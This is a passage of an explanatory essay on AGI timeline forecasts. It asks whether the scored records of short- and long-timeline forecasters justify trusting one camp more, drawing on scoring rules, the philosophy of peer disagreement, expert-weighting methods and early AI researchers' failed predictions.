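# Do past forecasting records justify trusting one AGI-timeline camp more than the other?

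## The two camps, scored forecasts and epistemic peers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Present systems do some of that work very well and some of it badly, and the people who study them disagree about how long the rest will take. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and amateurs have all published predicted dates, some before 2030 and others around the middle of the century or well after it.

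A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The short-timeline camp includes forecasters whose median is within about ten years. The long-timeline camp includes those whose median is decades away and those who doubt that current methods will reach AGI at all. A median around 2040 falls between the two camps, and it matters little which one it is assigned to.

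The two camps have seen much the same evidence, which makes the dispute awkward. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. (Language models drafted most of the review and its human authors checked it, so it serves better as a guide to the literature than as an authority.) If the evidence does not settle the matter, an onlooker may ask which forecasters have done better in the past.

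### What the dates are dates for

Forecasters use "AGI" to mean different milestones. The strictest definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI specialists, skilled generalist forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the panel's eighth wave, defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

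Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the best-known short-timeline forecasters who publish detailed, regular updates, work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition requires more skill than LEAP's but is otherwise looser, since it sets no price limit and doesn't require the system to be on sale. It isn't obvious which of the two milestones would come first.

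The wording of a question can change forecast dates substantially. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047 and whose median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The first phrase means, roughly, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues read the second as also requiring that the machines be deployed in the economy, which would account for part of the gap. They also report that framing the question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. So two forecasters who use different words may differ by a decade without disagreeing about AI.

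### Medians in 2026

The table gives recent medians from both sides. Metaculus is a website that lets anyone submit a forecast and publishes an aggregate. Its row comes from the site's list of AGI questions as of July 26, 2026.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about mid-2029 |
| Eli Lifland | the same | about mid-2033 |
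| Metaculus users | "first general AI system", on the site's own criteria | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI as LEAP defines it, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | the same | 2050 |

The first two rows involve some arithmetic. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median as December 2030 and Lifland's as January 2035. In April they moved both about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. When a commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* read the new chart as showing a 50% chance by July 2029, the reply was "Yes". In August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead described their timelines as slightly shorter again. A commenter on that update put Kokotajlo's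 median less than two and a half years away, which would mean early 2029 at the latest.

Kokotajlo forecasts milestones other than AGI, so a date attributed to him in the press may be for one of those. One is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His April median for that was mid-2028. Another is the full automation of AI research and development, for which he gave a median of the end of 2028 in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in the summer of 2026.

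Both ends of the table also carry conditions, and both conditions pull the date forward. Since August the AI Futures authors have forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The LEAP medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert and the median superforecaster each give an 80% chance. (Strictly, panellists forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could trail the thing itself.)

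The LEAP experts put 25% on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability of arrival before 2100, roughly removes the condition and gives 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the even-odds date around 2057. This is crude, because medians of separate answers can't always be multiplied like this, but it shows that the gap between the camps is, if anything, larger than in the table. The typical long-timeline forecaster still gives AGI a substantial chance, about one in five, of arriving by 2039.

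According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median also moved, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. In surveys of AI researchers, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The camps reflect what people believed at a particular date, and many people have since left the camp they were in.

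### Camp and profession

Most published forecasting records group people by profession, usually as domain experts or superforecasters. Organisers choose the experts for their knowledge of the subject. The superforecasters are generalists who ranked near the top in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that came due within about a year. These two groups are not the same as the short- and long-timeline camps. In 2022 the experts did roughly have the shorter timelines and the superforecasters the longer ones, though their dates did not match those of the camps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year, the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did.

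By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than experts did, a reversal of the previous order, though both groups were still in the long camp. On another question in the same LEAP wave, superforecasters still expected a smaller impact from AI than experts did. Panellists rated the impact that AI will have had by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Neither group, then, consistently expects slower progress than the other.

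Lifland is in the short camp but is also a superforecaster, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes him as ranked first on RAND's forecasting initiative. Counting his accuracy as part of the superforecasters' record would use it to support a group whose median forecast is 2047.

It is also unclear which camp old scores should count for when a forecaster has changed camps, as he has. In 2021 his median for transformative AI, a milestone close to AGI, was about 2060. By July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, his AGI median was about 2050. It was 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by that December. On the ten-year definition he joined the short camp only during 2024, so he earned any earlier credit while he had longer timelines. Kokotajlo made a similar shift earlier, from perhaps 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020. The 2070 figure is Lifland's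 later guess, based on the 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave in 2018 to human-level machine intelligence by 2040.

Ideally, we would compare the scores of forecasters with different AGI dates, but such comparisons are rare. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes one, based on a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments for 2025. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nine in ten of all respondents expected the milestone by 2040, so the survey included few people with long timelines.

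A person may have long timelines and still expect AI systems to improve quickly on benchmarks, because they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is. In the same analysis, Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. If the two differ mainly over what benchmarks prove, they could forecast next year's scores equally well and still have AGI timelines that are decades apart.

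A profession's record is therefore only a proxy for a camp's record. It may be a useful one where the two match, as they roughly did in 2022, but that has to be checked each time.

### How a forecast earns a score

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known. Before that, nobody can score a forecast on it, however confident or well argued. Afterwards there are several ways to score it, and the results depend somewhat on which one is used.

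Take a yes-or-no question, and let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gave to "yes". Let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of the forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

and a forecaster's overall Brier score is the average of this over all their resolved questions. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so one should check the version before comparing scores across studies.)

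The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

ln *p* if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not.

Here zero is again perfect, and worse forecasts earn larger negative numbers.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast whether some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year. Anna says 10%, Ben says 25%, and the system passes. Anna's Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben's is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Their log scores are ln 0.10 ≈ −2.30 and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. Ben does better on both, though both thought the system would probably fail. Ben gave the actual outcome 2.5 times as much probability as Anna did, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The gap between their log scores, about 0.92, is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

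If the system had failed, Anna would have had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 to Ben's 0.0625. One question is weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Suppose Anna always says 10% and Ben always says 25% on ten unrelated questions, and one of the ten events happens. Anna's average Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.1125, so Anna does better overall, even though she did much worse on the event that happened, which is the one people will remember. She is also well calibrated, because events she gave a 10% chance happened about one time in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur, and it is only part of forecasting skill. A forecaster who knew only the overall frequency and always gave it as the answer would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

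The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster who wants the best expected score has to state what they really believe. If you believe the probability is *q* and you state *p*, your expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is lowest at *p* = *q*. A similar calculation works for the log score.

The Brier and log scores diverge on events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. If one person gave 1% to something that happened and another gave 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.61 and −6.91, a gap that corresponds to a tenfold likelihood ratio. Someone who said 0% gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a log score of minus infinity. The two rules can therefore rank the same forecasters differently when a set of questions contains a few big surprises.

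This arithmetic can't yet be applied to AGI itself. If the camps shared a definition, a question such as "Will AGI exist by the end of 2030?" would separate them sharply. Kokotajlo's median implies better than even odds, while the LEAP experts give about 20% by 2039 and so must give less by 2030. But the question has not resolved, and Sarma and colleagues point out that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI prediction. The existing scores come from questions about other things, such as benchmark results, company revenues and political events.

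### Epistemic peers

Philosophers who write about disagreement call someone your epistemic peer if, before looking at the disputed question, you judge them as likely as you are to be right about it. The judgement has to come first, because otherwise you could deny anyone peer status simply for disagreeing with you. An onlooker can apply the same idea to two other people, or to two camps.

Suppose a short-timeline forecaster gives 50% to AGI by some date and a long-timeline forecaster gives 10%. An onlooker who regards them as peers and averages their forecasts gets 30%. Giving the first forecaster three times the weight of the second yields 40%, and the reverse weighting yields 20%. Can scored records show that the camps are not peers, and so justify 40% or 20% over 30%?

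## How a scored record can justify unequal weight

An onlooker needs a reason to think one camp is more likely to be right before moving from 30% to 40% or 20%. A record of past forecasts might provide that reason, but agreeing with the camp about AGI can't, because AGI is the matter in dispute. Philosophers who write about disagreement have worked out when a record would justify the move.

### Who seemed likelier to be right beforehand

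Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who judge the same claim from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Elga argues that your confidence that you are the one who got it right should equal your confidence beforehand that you would be right if such a dispute arose. "Beforehand" here means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed claim and whatever you know of your friend's, not necessarily earlier in time.

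If you put your chance of being right at 50%, you regard the friend as a peer and should treat the two conclusions as equally likely to be correct. Elga calls this the equal weight view, a slightly misleading name because his rule also covers friends you rate above or below yourself. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you give yourself an 80% chance of being right in any dispute on a hot day. When one comes, you should be 80% confident that you are right. Ratings can also vary by subject, so a friend can be your peer in arithmetic and less than a peer on euthanasia.

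For the two camps, the exercise is to ignore their AGI dates and ask which group you would expect to be nearer the truth if they disagreed about the timing of some milestone in AI. An onlooker who favours the short camp three to one has a reason for 40%. Elga does not say how to reach such a rating, which he treats as a separate and very large question with different answers for weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbours.

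Elga does rule out one way of reaching it. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in each dispute, then after a hundred disputes you would expect to have been right in about seventy and be almost certain of having been right in more than half. You could then conclude that you are the better judge. He finds this absurd because you have only compared your friend's calls with your own. It would be absurd even if you were the better judge, since the comparison gave you no evidence of that.

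A reader with short timelines would make the same mistake by marking every 2050 forecast as an error and then citing those errors against the long camp. So would a sceptic who counted every 2029 forecast as hype. A resolved question shows which forecasts were right, as a photograph of the finish would show the horse-race judges which horse won.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, turns this thought into a principle he calls Independence, which says that when you decide how much someone's opinion on a question should move you, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on that question. His standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends work out their shares in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed and checked with a calculator, each was right equally often. Each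 should now take the two answers about equally seriously. If one friend had been right three times out of four, Independence would allow the other to defer to that friend.

Independence still lets you consider how an opinion was formed. In a variant of the example, you have worked the sum several times on paper and on a calculator, and your friend claims to have done the same. Christensen thinks you may stay confident, because two such careful people are so unlikely to sincerely disagree. You know that you aren't joking or drunk, but you can't be as sure about your friend. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43. Similarly, an onlooker may give a camp credit for publishing explicit models or correcting its mistakes, but not for reaching a conclusion the onlooker already found plausible.

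### When the two sides disagree about everything nearby

Real disputes are messier than disagreements over a restaurant bill. Elga describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these linked questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it and doesn't count her as a peer.

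One could object that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions. Elga replies that Ann would then have too little of her outlook left to form a definite opinion of Beth's judgement. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her view on whether those skills predict good moral judgement depends on the moral views she has just set aside.

The AGI dispute is tangled too. The camps disagree about whether benchmark scores measure real ability, whether current methods will keep improving and how much AI will speed up AI research. Someone who sides with one camp on all of these questions will rate the other poorly without looking at its predicted dates for AGI. But some of the linked claims resolve, unlike those in Ann and Beth's dispute. If someone forecasts that an AI system will reach a given benchmark score by December, both camps can check whether it did.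 Forecasters' scores on such questions give an outsider some evidence that doesn't depend on either camp's views.

The same problem arises when the onlooker has to choose which resolved questions count. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI will not accept a record made up of benchmark forecasts, and this objection comes from the disputed views themselves. Elga's point about Beth's mathematics applies almost unchanged. The onlooker needs some reason to think that accuracy on the scored questions predicts accuracy about AGI, and the camps may disagree about that too.

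Christensen doubts that disagreement removes the neutral grounds for assessing someone as completely as Elga suggests. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, and that might support some assessment. Christensen proposes that the pressure to change your mind should depend on how strong your neutral reasons are for thinking well of the other side. As the area of disagreement widens, those reasons weaken and the pressure gradually decreases. He prefers this to a rule that you must give way unless you have neutral reasons to think yourself the better judge, because under that rule a stranger who disputed nearly all your beliefs could force you to give them up.

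His almanac example shows what a long run of disagreements can establish. Suppose 99% of almanacs get 98% of their facts right, the other 1% get only 1% right, and you have good reason to be sure yours is a sound one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours once, you should become much less sure of that fact, since either book may be wrong. If it contradicts yours on seventeen facts in a row, one of the two is almost certainly a bad almanac, and it is probably the stranger's. You can tell which only because you had separate grounds for trusting your own. Similarly, an onlooker who sees the camps disagree on one AI question after another can conclude that at least one of them is badly wrong somewhere, but needs an outside check to tell which.

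### Kelly's objection

So far, only the forecasters' opinions have counted as evidence. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this leaves out the evidence on which they formed those opinions. Suppose two peers study the same material, which supports giving a hypothesis 20%, but one gives it 80% and the other 20%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and they would have ended there whatever the material supported. Kelly says the original evidence "gets completely swamped" by facts about what people happen to believe. He prefers the total evidence view, on which the material and the opinions both count and the person who read the material correctly may move less.

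Christensen defends the 50% for the person who read the material correctly, because she can check her reasoning against a peer's opinion but not against her own. But he agrees with Kelly about a third party who can study the material herself. She should conclude that it supports 20%, notice that one of the two forecasters agrees and the other doesn't, and end up below 50%. An onlooker to the AGI dispute is in this third party's position, so one who can judge the evidence on AI progress shouldn't stop at an average of the two camps, however well chosen the weights. Kelly accepts that someone with only the opinions to go on should give peers equal weight.

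Kelly also thinks that Elga's ban on scoring yourself right goes too far. If, over a term of seminars, a classmate you took for a peer keeps offering flimsy arguments and weak replies to objections, Kelly holds that you may reasonably stop regarding the classmate as a peer, provided the arguments really are flimsy. He admits that a dogmatist who misses good arguments might feel just as justified. On his view, a long-timeline reader may trust the short camp less for its extrapolations if they are in fact bad, and a short-timeline reader may trust the long camp less for its scepticism on the same condition. Both will be sure they meet the condition, so Kelly's view does little to settle their disagreement. A scored record is useful because Elga, Christensen and Kelly can all accept it as evidence of reliability.

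Such evidence is easier to find in some fields than in others. In a note to the longer manuscript of the paper, Kelly contrasts weather forecasting, which produces uncontroversial track records, with metaphysics, which produces hardly any. AGI forecasting falls between the two, since only its smaller questions have resolved.

The number of people in a camp is a poor substitute for a forecasting record. Elga accepts that 99 peers who assessed a question independently should outweigh your own view. But Kelly points out that numbers mean little unless people reached their views independently. He cites G. A. Cohen's observation that philosophers trained at Harvard tended to reject a distinction that those trained at Oxford accepted. A student who believes something because a teacher does adds nothing to the weight of the teacher's opinion. If many people in one camp took their dates from the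 same two or three models, the camp should count as only two or three opinions.

### Bayesian weights

None of these philosophers gives a formula. Even "equal weight" is hard to define. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) tried several obvious Bayesian definitions in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* and rejected them as untenable. Averaging can also go wrong, as in a simple case from Christensen. You are 92% sure of something and then learn that a peer, working separately, is 91% sure. The peer's agreement should make you more confident, but averaging makes you less confident. Averaging is therefore a convention, and the methods below are ways of choosing weights for the average.

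Bayes' rule gives the most direct method. Let π*ᵢ* be the weight forecaster *i* has before anyone looks at the record, equal for everyone if the onlooker regards them as peers. Let *Lᵢ* be the product of the probabilities that forecaster *i* gave to what actually happened, over all the resolved questions. The new weight is

*wᵢ* = π*ᵢLᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* π*ⱼLⱼ*

For two forecasters, this means multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for each question in turn. In the earlier example, Anna always forecast 10%, Ben always forecast 25%, and one event in ten came true. Anna's forecasts gave those outcomes a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.0387, and Ben's gave them 0.25 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.0188. The ratio is about 2.1 to 1, so equal starting weights become 67% for Anna and 33% for Ben. Their combined forecast for an eleventh question is about 15%.

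The gap between two forecasters' total log scores therefore determines their relative weights. A three-to-one weight, enough to raise 30% to 40% in the AGI example, requires a total lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Ben gained 0.92 on a single surprise in the previous section, so two surprises of that size would more than justify three to one if the onlooker took the formula at face value.

The order of the evidence doesn't affect the answer when an onlooker applies Bayes' rule to the whole record, because the formula multiplies. Kelly objects in his longer manuscript that order can matter on Elga's rules. If you discover your agreements with a friend before your disagreements, you grant the friend peer status and then may not withdraw it.

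The formula has three weaknesses. It permanently gives zero weight to a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened. It also assumes that one forecaster's probabilities are correct, so a small, steady advantage soon earns almost all the weight. If Anna and Ben continued at the same rate for 100 questions, the ratio would be about 1,400 to 1, though Ben's average Brier score would be only 0.0225 worse than hers. Both might be wrong, and a mixture of their forecasts might beat either. Finally, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes account of the earlier outcomes. Most forecasters answer related questions separately, so one surprise about AI progress can count against them several times.

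### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for cases where experts must estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure. He described the method, usually called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and risk analysts have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

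The analyst mixes the unknown quantities with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon learn, and the experts do not. For every question an expert gives three numbers: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below. The three numbers cut the range into four bins, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the answers to *N* seed questions are in, the analyst works out the fraction *sₖ* of true values that fell into each bin and measures the mismatch as

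*I* = Σ*ₖ sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. For a reasonable number of seeds it is approximately

*C* = 1 − *F*(2*NI*)

where *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With twenty seeds, a calibrated expert expects two true values to fall outside the 5%–95% range. If four do, two at each end, and the other sixteen split evenly around the median, the calibration score is about 0.62. If eight do, four at each end, it drops to about 0.006.

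An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormously wide ranges, so the classical model has a second score for information. The analyst picks a range from *L* to *U* wide enough to hold every expert's answers and the truth. With *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ as the expert's three numbers, *q*₀ = *L* and *q*₄ = *U*, the information score for one question is

ln(*U* − *L*) + Σ*ₖ pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/(*qₖ* − *qₖ*₋₁))

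averaged over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, unless calibration falls below a cutoff α, in which case the weight is zero. The analyst can choose the α that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seeds.

Information scores seldom differ between experts by more than a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands. Calibration therefore largely determines the weights, and one or two experts often receive nearly all the weight. The format would suit AGI dates well, since panels such as LEAP already collect quartiles for them. An analyst would also need the same panelists' ranges on resolved questions and an argument that those questions resemble the arrival of AGI.

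### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Unequal weights nearly always beat equal weights when the analyst tests them on the same seed questions used to set them. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the rest.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time in fourteen studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, a margin that chance could easily produce. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question.

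Abigail Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), used larger splits on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. When they tested the weights on the same seeds that had set them, performance weights beat the plain average in 32 of the 33 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, performance weights won in 26, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. This is the best evidence in the method's favour, though it comes from a team that includes its inventor. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts had about three-quarters of the plain average's calibration score, but their narrower ranges made them roughly twice as informative. They came out ahead because the final score multiplies calibration by informativeness. Someone choosing between AGI dates might reasonably prefer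 the plain average's wider, better-calibrated ranges.

Economists have generally had less success with weighting forecasts by their past accuracy. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) showed how to do it, and many economists refined the idea. But *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) found that simple averages tended to beat more elaborate weights, a repeated finding it called the forecast combination puzzle. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre and colleagues, 2013) tested many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Some beat the simple average at times, mostly for inflation, but the gains were too modest and unstable to make a strong case for replacing it.

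Forecasting tournaments give some support to unequal weighting. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 geopolitical events. Polls of forecasters working in teams beat prediction markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the combined forecasts for miscalibration. Without these adjustments, the polls did worse than the markets. Because the researchers made all three adjustments together, the result doesn't show how much the records contributed. The participants also answered many questions that were resolved quickly, which made it comparatively easy to identify good forecasters.

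### Why estimated weights lose

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attribute the puzzle to estimation error. The ideal weights may well be unequal, but analysts have to estimate them from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the ideal weights would improve it.

Two forecasters' errors, measured over many questions, average out to zero and are unrelated, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the first forecaster gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the combination is

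*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂²

This error is smallest at *w*\* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). Any other weight *w* adds (*w* − *w*\*)²(σ₁² + σ₂²) to it. Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only if the estimate is usually closer to *w*\* than one half is.

The table shows how many questions that takes. If the errors are roughly normal, the variance of the estimated weight is about 4*w*\*²(1 − *w*\*)²/*n* after *n* independent questions. The table gives the *n* at which this variance equals the squared distance between *w*\* and one half.

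| Error variance of the worse forecaster (better = 1) | Ideal weight on the better forecaster | Extra error from using equal weights | Independent questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.8% | about 120 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 4% | about 23 |
| 2 | 67% | 12.5% | about 7 |

When two forecasters are close in skill, the right weights take a long record to find and improve little on equal weights. A short record is enough to show that one forecaster is much worse than the other. Weighting by a record of ten questions would do worse than equal weighting in the first two rows of the table and better in the third.

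Forecasters who share information tend to miss in the same direction, which makes the estimate more fragile. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the ideal weight on the better one becomes

*w*\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With error variances of 1 and 1.5, the optimal weight on the better forecaster passes 100% once the correlation between their errors, ρ, exceeds about 0.82, so the worse forecaster gets a negative weight. A small mistake about ρ can then change the weights by a lot. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring correlations when estimating weights, even though the correlations are real. Two camps that read the same papers and watch the same AI releases probably have highly correlated errors.

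### Weights pulled back towards equality

An onlooker doesn't have to choose between trusting the record fully and ignoring it. Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly, in *The use of prior information in forecast combination* (1990), proposed starting from equal weights and letting the data pull the weights away from them. In its simplest form, with *K* forecasters and an estimated weight *ŵᵢ* for each, the partial weight is

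λ*ŵᵢ* + (1 − λ)/*K*

where λ runs from 0, for a plain average, to 1, for full trust in the record. With two forecasters, let *d* be the distance between the ideal weight and one half, and let *v* be the variance of the estimated weight. The best choice is then

λ = *d*²/(*d*² + *v*)

At the break-even points in the table, *d*² and *v* are equal, so λ is one half, and the partial weights lose half as much as either equal or fully estimated weights. If the worse forecaster's error variance is 1.5, the best λ is about 0.26 after eight questions and about 0.81 after a hundred. Nobody knows *d* exactly, so the onlooker has to judge in advance how large a difference in skill is plausible.

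An analyst can also pull Bayesian weights toward the prior by raising each likelihood *Lᵢ* to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior weight. A power of one half turns the ratio of 2.1 to 1 between Anna and Ben into about 1.4 to 1, which cuts Anna's weight from 67% to 59%. This also roughly allows for linked questions. If forty questions carry only as much information as ten independent ones, a power of one quarter gives them the influence of ten.

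Suppose a record, taken at face value, favours the short camp by three to one, giving that camp a weight of 75%. Someone who sets λ at one half would give it 62.5%, which would raise the combined forecast in the AGI example from 30% with equal weights to 35%.

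## Old predictions of machine intelligence by researchers

Sceptics of short timelines often point out that AI researchers have predicted thinking machines before. The deadlines for those predictions have passed, so anyone can check them, but scoring them is harder. Most of the researchers gave a single year or a vague span without probabilities, which rules out Brier and log scores. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts and found it difficult to learn much of value, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. Evaluating the predictions requires reading what each researcher wrote, and some of the famous quotations look different in context.

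### Forecasts from 1955 to 1970

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name. They wanted ten people to spend two months working out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over one summer. This was far too optimistic, but the proposal gave no date for human-level AI, so it isn't a good example of a failed timeline prediction.

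Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and another would write music that critics found beautiful. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces many early predictions, including Simon's, to their original sources.

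Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This reading seems generous to Simon, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon's claim about what machines would technically be able to do by 1980 was wrong.

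Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. The word "may" makes that claim almost impossible to refute. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

The most extreme quotation attributed to Minsky is also the least reliable. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The *Life* quotation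 is too unreliable to count in a record of failed forecasts.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closest to giving a modern forecast, with a range and a condition. In 1959 he thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not arrive within a century. If it did, he guessed it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. His 1962 estimate was 1978, and his 1970 estimate was sixteen years later, about 1994, give or take ten years. All his ranges were too narrow.

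Not all early researchers shared the founders' expectations. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, but the third and largest group has not been. The survey did not measure how confident respondents were. According to one colleague, McCarthy set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but in 1977 he told a journalist that it would take "five to 500 years".

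Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. So "they always say it's twenty years away" is a poor description of the field's history, because many leading researchers said it for a while, were embarrassed, and mostly stopped for decades.

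### Ninety-five dated predictions

The academic case against timeline forecasts relies largely on one small dataset. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those 95.

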